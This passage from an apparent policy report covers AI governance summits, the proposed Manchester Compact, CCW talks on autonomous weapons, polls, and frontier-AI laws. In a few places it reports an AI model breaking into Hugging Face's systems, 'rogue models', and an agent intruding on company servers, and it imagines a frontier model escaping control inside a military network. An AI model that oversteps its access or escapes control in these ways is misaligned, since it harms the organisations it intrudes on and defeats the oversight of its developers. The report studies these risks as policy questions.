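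The change of government in Washington explains much of the shift in the US position at the summits. The Biden administration signed the Seoul texts. Three weeks after Donald Trump took office, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. By the New Delhi summit, the White House official Michael Kratsios was saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as Time reported. The United States still endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may accept cooperation if it is voluntary.

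Britain also refused to sign in Paris. The Law Gazette suggests that its reasons were the opposite of the American ones, since a British spokesperson complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. But Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, although it is weaker on both, which makes this explanation less convincing. Britain may simply have wanted to avoid a disagreement with the United States, though this is a guess.

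The hosts and many of the new participants also had different priorities. Poorer countries that cannot buy enough computing power have reason to care more about access to AI than about whether an American company can switch off its latest model. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank building up countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Summits had also become places to announce investments, and talk of catastrophe does not fit well with that purpose.

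Official institutes and summit projects also dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart removed the word that June. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* recounts that the international network of such institutes had done the same by December. At New Delhi, organisers renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons", according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), and the declaration calls it the "Trusted AI Commons".

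The incidents of July 2026 did not immediately reverse the trend. In early September, all members of the G20, a group of large economies, backed the American-led Carolina Principles. The principles favour existing regulators over new ones, and rules about demonstrated harms over rules about hypothetical ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

This distinction between demonstrated and hypothetical harms works well for most products, because a regulator can wait for the first injuries and then act. It works less well for loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face made temporary loss of control a demonstrated harm by any normal standard, and the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen pointed to rogue models at the same meeting. But a permanent loss of control would stay hypothetical until it happened, and rules made then would come too late.

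### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 to sign it as the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four guardrails, which come to this:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
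2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The first guardrail is better than it looks because it covers noticing a problem as well as stopping it, and OpenAI failed to notice a problem in July. Incident reporting would address another known failure, OpenAI's silence about the German website. But the guardrails contain no thresholds, deadlines or penalties. The original wording, "AI does what we want", also leaves unclear who "we" are, so an autonomous weapon that kills exactly the people its commander wants dead would meet that standard.

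Burnham had announced the idea in September and presented Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Along with the plan, he published a letter on loss of control from the AI Security Institute. The institute is due to propose international standards before the G20's leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Britain leads the G20 in 2027 and hopes a deal will be signed at a summit that November, which is a long wait given how quickly the institute has found AI's cyber abilities to be improving.

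Britain's Budget provided another £500 million, but that also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the share for testing frontier models could be much smaller. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a British AI law.

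The United States is the largest obstacle to the compact. Trump had already written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that a White House official said the same month that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The compact may survive that objection, since none of the four guardrails needs a new international body. American policy is also less settled than Trump's post suggests, because his advisers disagree over AI strategy, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026).

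China is more willing to talk about global rules but has its own plans for them. In July, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on an article in *Politico*, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and the tight schedule as Burnham's main difficulties. The "coalition of the willing" in its headline suggests a fallback in which the countries that agree go ahead without the others. That would be easier to achieve, but nearly all frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, so a compact without those two countries would cover few of the systems it is meant to govern.

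G20 decisions need consensus. Every member could back the Carolina Principles because they were mostly about what governments should refrain from doing. Burnham is asking for more, and Britain itself backed the principles three months ago.

### Why the summits leave weapons aside

The Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), opens by noting that it covers only civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Governments that wanted to discuss weapons in Paris had to do so in a separate statement, which supported human oversight in warfare and restrictions on fully autonomous military systems. Only 26 of the 60 countries agreed to it, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. Britain and the United States did not. There are also separate summits on military AI.

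The two best-known AI laws in Europe both exempt military AI. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. If an army lends its crowd-monitoring software to the police for a football match, the Act applies to that use, because the software is no longer used exclusively for those purposes. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its own convention on AI for signature in 2024, and Article 3 excludes national defence altogether.

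Part of the reason is legal. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes defence from the Council's powers. The AI Act also states that international law, including the law of war, is a better framework for the use of lethal force. This is reasonable, because a rule that forbids AI systems to endanger people's health, though sensible for lifts, would not make sense for missiles.

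The political reason is probably stronger at the summits, where no statute prevents governments from addressing weapons. Armies do not want to discuss their software in public, and a draft that restricted weapons would lose many signatures, as the Paris figures show. Arms negotiators already had a forum in the CCW, where any state can block a decision. Keeping weapons out of the summits protected the texts on civilian AI from being blocked in the same way.

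Critics of the military exemptions object that military and civilian AI are hard to separate, because the same general-purpose model can draft emails for a bank and rank targets for an air force. While the AI Act was being drafted, human rights groups such as Amnesty International and European Digital Rights argued that a blanket exemption for national security would become a loophole, because governments decide for themselves what counts as national security.

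The separation is most harmful for decision-support software such as Israel's Lavender, which the CCW's definition also leaves out. The AI Act would not apply to a European version made only for an army, so no AI-specific rule would require anyone to test its error rate or record how long officers spent on each name it flagged. A similar gap would exist for a frontier model that escaped control inside a military network, because the summits that discussed control left out military uses and the arms talks are about weapons.

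António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has tried to bring the subjects together. Tanner and colleagues report that when he opened the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, he called for global rules on AI and, again, for controls on autonomous weapons. He had little chance of getting both there, because the resolution that created the Dialogue limited it to non-military uses.

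### What surveys find

Polls matter more in the weapons debate than in most others because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that refers to "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons violate the clause, so both sides have an interest in what the public thinks.

Ipsos has polled people about autonomous weapons for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and, with Reuters, about AI in general. The Future of Life Institute surveyed Americans about loss of control over AI, and YouGov surveyed British adults on the same subject for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI. The Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on the subject, asked Americans about AI's risks more broadly.

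| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 4,446 US adults | Should the government use AI to determine the target of a military strike? | 48% never, 24% yes, 28% unsure |
| Ipsos for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, late 2020 | Nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries | How do you feel about using weapons in war that select and attack targets without human intervention? | 62% opposed, 21% in favour, 17% unsure |
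| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Should companies develop superhuman AI, and when? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as fast as now, without regulation |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should developers have to prove their systems safe before release? Should the law ban AI smarter than humans? | 87% yes to proof, 60% yes to a ban |
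| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | How high are AI's risks and benefits for society? | 57% rated the risks high, 25% the benefits |

The questions are shortened. The answers show that more people oppose than support machines that choose targets, and that most people want proof of safety before companies build much more powerful AI. But the 2025 question on military strikes also covers decision-support software, so it is not really a poll on autonomous weapons. The larger Ipsos survey is about autonomous weapons, but it predates the war in Ukraine.

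The figures on superhuman AI probably overstate fear. People find it hard to tell a pollster that companies should not have to prove their products safe, and the 64% combines people who would accept the technology after testing with people who never want it. When Pew asked those who rated the risks high to explain why in their own words, the most common answer, at 27%, was that AI weakens people's abilities and their connections with each other. This concern is closer to passive loss of control than to a model escaping from a laboratory.

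Opinion on weapons also depends on the circumstances, as Michael Horowitz found in two survey experiments with Americans, published in 2016. People were much more willing to use autonomous weapons when they read that the weapons would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them when other countries or armed groups were doing so. An army at war can usually make both claims, so the majorities against these weapons may disappear once a war starts.

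### Is "killer robots" a helpful name?

Campaigners chose the phrase "killer robots" because it is memorable and they needed public attention to get a treaty. The term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" would not have filled a press conference in 2013. "Killer robots" also makes their objection clear, since the weapons are machines that kill.

The term "killer robots" can mislead, because people who imagine a walking robot may not recognise the problem in a small drone or a ship's anti-missile gun. It also encourages confusion with loss of control, even among specialists in AI policy. The AI Now Institute (2026), a research group critical of the technology industry, wrote that the Bletchley summit emphasised future risks "from bioweapons to killer robots", but the Bletchley Declaration does not mention autonomous weapons.

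Films seem to play a part in public opposition to autonomous weapons. In a survey experiment published in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to these weapons. This is partly a correlation, and people who dislike such weapons may just enjoy such films. But the finding makes the phrase "killer robots" a risky basis for policy, because people who oppose the Terminator may not oppose a drone that seeks out and attacks howitzers. The phrase works as the name of a campaign, but using it in a treaty or a survey question would be a mistake.

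### Does talk of runaway AI distract from present harms?

The AI Now Institute recalls that the Bletchley summit's focus on future dangers set off a heated debate about the need to return to existing harms. After the New Delhi summit, Amnesty International named predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions among those harms. It said that voluntary pledges could not replace enforceable rules, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). The worry is that ministers have limited time and will always pay more attention to a story about extinction than to one about a wrongly refused benefit.

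In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential threats from AI distract people from its present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about AI's existential threats, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about existential threats made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

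The experiments measured what readers think, but governments might still neglect one problem while working on another. The summits offer a rough test. If talk of runaway AI had been crowding out present harms, governments should have given those harms more attention once they dropped the subject. At New Delhi they dropped it but focused on investment and adoption instead, and Amnesty was just as dissatisfied. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, report criticism that companies had captured the event and that civil society groups had been physically shut out.

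Some remedies serve both concerns. Incident reporting and independent checks would help a family wrongly accused of benefit fraud as well as a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into, provided the rules cover both kinds of system. The two concerns compete more over money, because the money an institute spends on testing frontier models cannot also be used to audit welfare software.

### Do companies gain by warning about their own products?

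A company that says its product could end civilisation is also calling it extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors. Warnings can lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow but small competitors cannot. They also give executives access to the governments writing the rules. At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI companies proposed a standards framework that would have them share oversight with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged leaders to accept only if governments and civil society had a part in it and the results were enforceable.

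Self-interest is a poor explanation of the warnings as a whole. Wiener described the problem in 1960, when there was no AI industry, and Bengio and Hinton were not selling a model when they signed the statement on extinction. Companies can also profit from reassurances, so a financial interest is as much a reason to doubt those as to doubt the warnings. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, told the G20 meeting in September that governments should not regulate "theoretical and hypothetical harm".

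How companies act when caution has a downside for them is better evidence than what they say, and the record is mixed. OpenAI accepted expensive delays after the July break-in, but the delay to GPT-6 Astra was short. Anthropic has warned about loss of control for years, yet reportedly withheld its latest model from the British institute's testers. The safety frameworks still missing after Seoul would have required little more than staff time to write.

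## Negotiations on autonomous weapons

The AI summits could leave weapons aside because governments were already discussing them in Geneva, where they have met since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026, the governments gave themselves two more years to write "an instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it will be a treaty. Most of them wanted a treaty but did not get one, largely because of procedure.

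### How the CCW reaches decisions

States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework. Its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and munitions left unexploded after a war. Governments can add a protocol to regulate a new kind of weapon. They last did so in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

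The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol. The rule also applies to routine business. On the first day of the November conference, Russia held up the work by blocking the agenda.

The case for deciding by consensus is that the military powers take part because nobody can outvote them, and a rule about weapons achieves little if the countries that make the weapons ignore it. The case against it is that a government happy with no agreement can wait, while governments that want one keep making concessions to get it.

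Each state chooses which protocols to join, so it does not need a veto to avoid unwanted obligations. Israel, for example, has never joined the protocol on incendiary weapons. Russia could likewise let other states adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons without joining it. It still has a reason to object, because courts, allies and journalists would probably judge every army's weapons by a text that no major power had blocked.

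### From guiding principles to the 2026 report

Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and then states set up the group of governmental experts. In 2019 states endorsed eleven guiding principles, which include no bans. They confirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Under the principles, states should also consider the risk that terrorists might acquire the weapons, and should avoid describing machines as if they were human.

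Many governments then came to favour a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit the autonomous weapons that armies cannot use lawfully and regulate the rest. The group's 2023 mandate did not commit it to that approach. Its task was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (UNODA, 2025). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called this "far from negotiating an actual outcome" in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). According to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, states wanted the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but it took until September 2026, with only ten days of formal meetings a year.

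WILPF (2026) reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March, after a group of African states and others joined the call.

The group adopted its report on 4 September. Besides describing what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and requiring "control and human judgement", the report confirms that existing law and its prohibitions apply. It also lists measures to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life, and others to keep people accountable. Delegates described what was missing at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The main losses were:

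- the requirements that weapons be reliable and predictable, and that investigators be able to trace what a weapon did and why
- legal reviews of weapons after modification, which matter because a software update can change what a drone attacks
- the requirement that a person authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets
- a prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit, which Brazil considers part of existing law anyway
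- references to ethics

The American delegate said that the group had needed more time on some of these subjects, including when states should review modified weapons. That is a weak explanation for the deletions, because Ireland's delegate said that reviews after modification were in the chair's draft of 5 June, and Brazil's said that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version. Somebody objected to these provisions, and they were deleted because the group decides by consensus.

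### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with a fairly ambitious draft mandate to consider. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on new weapons, had released it on 23 October. Under the draft, states would negotiate for 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 and finish a draft protocol by the end of the talks. Seven countries had earlier asked for 25 days of talks and a draft protocol, all in 2027.

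*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to the draft. Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of who objected to what relies partly on what delegates told him, because the decisive meetings were closed. The wordings he reports are easier to trust because the conference displayed them on a screen.

| When | Wording | What it gave up |
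|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | "Negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" appear as alternatives, with new rules only "where necessary" | Certainty that there would be negotiations, a treaty or new law |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to "specify" and "codify" existing law | Most of the new law |
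| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The promise of a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate" and the promise of prohibitions |

Of the changes, replacing "protocol" with "instrument" weakened the text the most. A protocol is a treaty, which binds the states that join it. An instrument can be a treaty, but it can also be a declaration or a set of voluntary guidelines, which states can legally ignore.

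A mandate to draft "prohibitions and restrictions" would at least have obliged the drafters to ban some weapons and limit others, whatever the legal form. Russia reportedly objected to those words, although almost the same phrase is in the CCW's full title. The mandate no longer requires the talks to sort the weapons into those that existing law allows states to ban and those they can only regulate, but Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, still expects them to do so, according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026).

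The change of verb from "negotiate" to "elaborate" received the most attention but probably matters less. "Negotiate" suggests that governments have agreed to bargain towards a commitment, while "elaborate" means only to work out a text. The Russian delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Yet "elaborate" can lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia sponsored the UN resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted that convention five years later. Unlike the delegations discussing autonomous weapons, however, the cybercrime committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention.

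### Was it progress?

The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that the group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, a choice that states have put off until the drafting is finished. Any state can therefore object first to the text and then to its legal form.

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). This description has some basis, because the previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, while the new one is to write the instrument itself by a set date. If the states that wanted "consider and formulate" had won on Thursday, the group's task would again have been to "formulate", as in 2023. The United States and Russia also did not block the decision, which keeps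 them in the negotiations.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute described it as "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. In September, Austria's delegate had warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve any of the outstanding issues.

The new mandate is a small procedural advance, but it gives opponents no more reason to accept binding rules in 2028 than they had in 2026. It could still be useful if the drafters restore the measures deleted in September. Even voluntary rules on testing and software updates would help the armies that follow them, and would be a starting point for binding rules if a later government in Washington or Moscow dropped its country's opposition.

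### What the governments want

The United States warmly praised the September report and wants to continue in the CCW, but it favours voluntary rules over a treaty. In the September transcript, its delegate argued that states first need to clarify how existing law applies to these weapons. The delegate proposed more meetings, expert subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about what each army does. These are sensible ways to write a good text, but they could also delay a binding one for several years.

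Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions because it holds that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Its delegate added that the weapons have advantages and can reduce harm, which resembles Ronald Arkin's argument that machines might fight more humanely than human soldiers. Russia also regards the CCW as the only proper forum and calls discussion elsewhere counterproductive. This position benefits Russia because it can block any decision in the CCW.

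China's position is less clear. It supports developing rules within the CCW and asked in September for a "mutually acceptable mandate". In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Few weapons meet its definition, so such a ban would restrict it very little. China can also support rules in general while Russia and the United States block them.

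India wants the experts to keep deliberating. It worries that a treaty would stigmatise a new technology and hamper legitimate research. Its delegate said that states "inhabit different security realities". India has nuclear-armed rivals on two borders and trusts neither to keep an agreement that nobody can verify. It also opposes parallel sets of rules made in different forums.

Israel's short statement stressed that the report does not prejudge the legal nature of anything that follows, and that the CCW is the right forum. Israel has long argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel with the United States and Russia among the big arms producers whose opposition weakened the November agreement.

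Britain, which opposed a ban in 2013, now takes a cautious middle position. Its delegate asked for a mandate with "broad support" that would preserve the consensus reached in September, but did not call for negotiations. France and Germany are closer to the states that want a treaty. France said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that it would work towards whatever everyone could accept. Germany asked for "a meaningful instrument" without specifying its form. With Belgium and Singapore, they wrote a paper setting out the options for the conference. France and Germany both have large arms industries and armies that expect to fight alongside Americans, so they have reason to want rules that the United States also accepts.

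#### The states that want a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Brazil had spoken for 47 states in early September, and Algeria for the African members. Supporters of a protocol argue that governments wrote the existing law for people who choose targets, and that without common rules every state will interpret it in its own way. Norway also wants a treaty, one that combines binding prohibitions with practical guidelines. It says experts can settle the open questions during the negotiations.

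The usual figure for support for a binding instrument is 98 states, from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" one, which is a weaker claim. Even so, they are a large majority of the governments that have taken a position.

Singapore's delegate raised the best objection to the plan for a binding instrument. Such an instrument might be the gold standard, the delegate said, but if the states with the most advanced weapons stay out of it, "it would then hardly be considered effective".

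#### The Red Cross and its two prohibitions

The ICRC attends as an observer and cannot block decisions, but governments take it seriously. Its president and the UN Secretary-General first jointly appealed in 2023 for a treaty to be concluded by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

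The ICRC proposes two bans. One would cover autonomous weapons that target people, for the reasons of law and dignity given in earlier sections. The other would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The clearest example is a drone that keeps learning in the field, because it may behave differently from how it behaved in testing. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) notes that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A commander without this knowledge cannot judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

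The ban on targeting people is easier to write into law than the ban on unpredictable weapons, since a court can see what a weapon aims at. The ban on unpredictable weapons needs a threshold, because every trained image recogniser is somewhat unpredictable. Without one, the ban could cover either nearly all AI-guided weapons or hardly any. According to the ICRC's delegate, both bans had broad support in the expert group, but neither survived in the final text. The delegate wanted no more deliberation and said repeatedly that the old mandate was over.

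### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. Its First Committee, in which all UN members discuss disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Secretary-General should collect states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | States should hold consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
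| 2025 | The CCW should finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | The CCW should "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The resolutions' requests became much stronger, while the number of supporters hardly changed. Stop Killer Robots (2025) treated the 2025 wording as a mandate for urgency in Geneva, and a year later states explicitly asked for negotiations. The group of opponents also changed. India voted against the 2023 resolution, and the United States voted for it. By 2025 the United States was voting against, and in 2026 the five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

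These votes are not binding, and the count of 163 overstates support for a treaty, because a government that would accept only voluntary guidelines could also vote for negotiations on "an instrument". The votes do show that few governments oppose negotiations. But that made no difference in Geneva about three weeks after the 2026 vote, because one objection was enough to block a decision there.

### Summits and pledges on military AI

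Some governments have tried to agree on military AI without a treaty. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on its responsible use, and the documents from these summits are all voluntary.

| Summit | Document | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call to action | About 60 countries, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A "Blueprint for Action" on human involvement and risk | About 60 countries, including the United States but not China |
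| A Coruña, February 2026 | 20 principles, on matters such as chains of command, testing and training | 35 of the 85 countries present, without the United States or China |

Support fell as the documents became more practical. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma because governments want responsible limits but fear handicapping themselves against rivals that accept none. Strained relations between Europe and Washington also contributed to the fall in support.

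The United States launched a political declaration on military AI at the time of the Hague summit, and nearly 60 countries have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. Endorsing countries commit to having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to testing systems and training their users, and to being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers software that recommends targets, which the CCW's report leaves out. Its weakness is that nobody checks whether these countries comply.

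#### Human control of nuclear weapons

Some of the governments that resist rules on drones have made pledges on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The first version of the American declaration on military AI contained a similar sentence, but the version other countries endorsed in November 2023 did not. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either pledge.

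The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. Suppose AI software reports incoming missiles and a president has six minutes to respond. The president still decides, as the 2024 agreement requires, but has no more means of checking the report than an officer with 20 seconds for each name on a list. The words "informing and executing" in the 2022 pledge are meant to cover such cases.

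Nuclear pledges are easier to get because leaders already want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. A president gives up nothing by promising not to delegate that decision to AI, while an army that gave up autonomous drones might lose battles. The pledges are worth having, but they are poor evidence that the same governments would accept limits on autonomous conventional weapons.

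### A treaty made elsewhere

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will now have to act outside the CCW. Governments have done this twice before when they were disappointed with the CCW.

In May 1996, CCW members agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. That October, Canada invited any willing government to return to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of the following year, and 122 states signed in December 1997. In November 2006, a CCW review conference refused to start negotiations on a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway therefore began talks outside the CCW, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Each ban took well under two years from invitation to agreed text, which is less time than the CCW has now set aside for an autonomous weapons instrument of unknown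 status.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty. The mine ban still had a considerable effect. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them almost stopped. The United States also used very few for decades, partly because its allies could not help it lay them. The ban on cluster munitions has had less effect on countries outside it. Russia and Ukraine have used these weapons heavily, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

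Even countries that have joined a treaty may leave it when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia. Countries like these might one day want autonomous drones along their borders.

Autonomous weapons would be a harder case than either precedent. By the 1990s, many generals thought anti-personnel mines were of limited use, and photographs of injured children made the harm obvious. Armies now regard autonomy as one of the most valuable technologies they can buy, and victims of autonomous weapons are hard to tell apart from victims of ordinary drones. Compliance would also be harder to verify than it is for mines, which inspectors can count.

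There are two other routes. Panama's delegate suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol. The conference would probably face the same demand for consensus, so states might still be able to veto a protocol there. The General Assembly offers a better way around the veto. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. They could do that because the text was finished, whereas the September report on autonomous weapons is nowhere near a finished treaty text.

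Even governments that expect the CCW to fail have a reason to use the next two years. If the expert group produces a detailed draft and one or two states then refuse to make it binding, the others could take it to the UN General Assembly or to a conference of their own. South Africa's delegate warned in September that moving the talks would deepen divisions, and a treaty without the big arms producers would certainly cover fewer of the weapons that matter. But a treaty among willing states could include the two bans the ICRC wants, and its members could refuse to buy, host or help to operate the weapons it forbids. American forces rely on bases and partners in many countries, so such refusals could constrain the United States a little even if it never signed, though they would have much less effect on Russia.

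## Rules for keeping frontier AI under control

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for twelve years, but they are holding no comparable treaty talks on loss of control over AI. The binding rules come from the European Union and a few American states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three such states: California, New York and Illinois.

The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and its Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. New York rewrote its RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in March 2026 to match California's SB 53, and the two laws are now nearly identical, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

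| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, with fines possible since 2 August | Yes, since 1 January | No, starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Computing used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
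| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Can officials stop a dangerous model? | Yes, on the EU market | No | No |

All three laws cover models based on the amount of computing used to train them. California's threshold is 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) additions or multiplications, and the EU's is a tenth of that. The main advantage of this measure is that a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than an older one above it. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

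The two state laws put most of their duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for those that don't.

### Assessing and publishing

Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) promise to define measurable levels of risk, test their models against them and leave a margin for error. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. In it, they explain why they consider the risks acceptable and include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. They also describe how they use the model to build or supervise other models, which matters if a flaw can pass from one model to another.

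The Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused.

California's law relies more on public disclosure. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades control. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require outside evaluation, so a company could apparently comply by truthfully reporting that no outside evaluator had tested the model.

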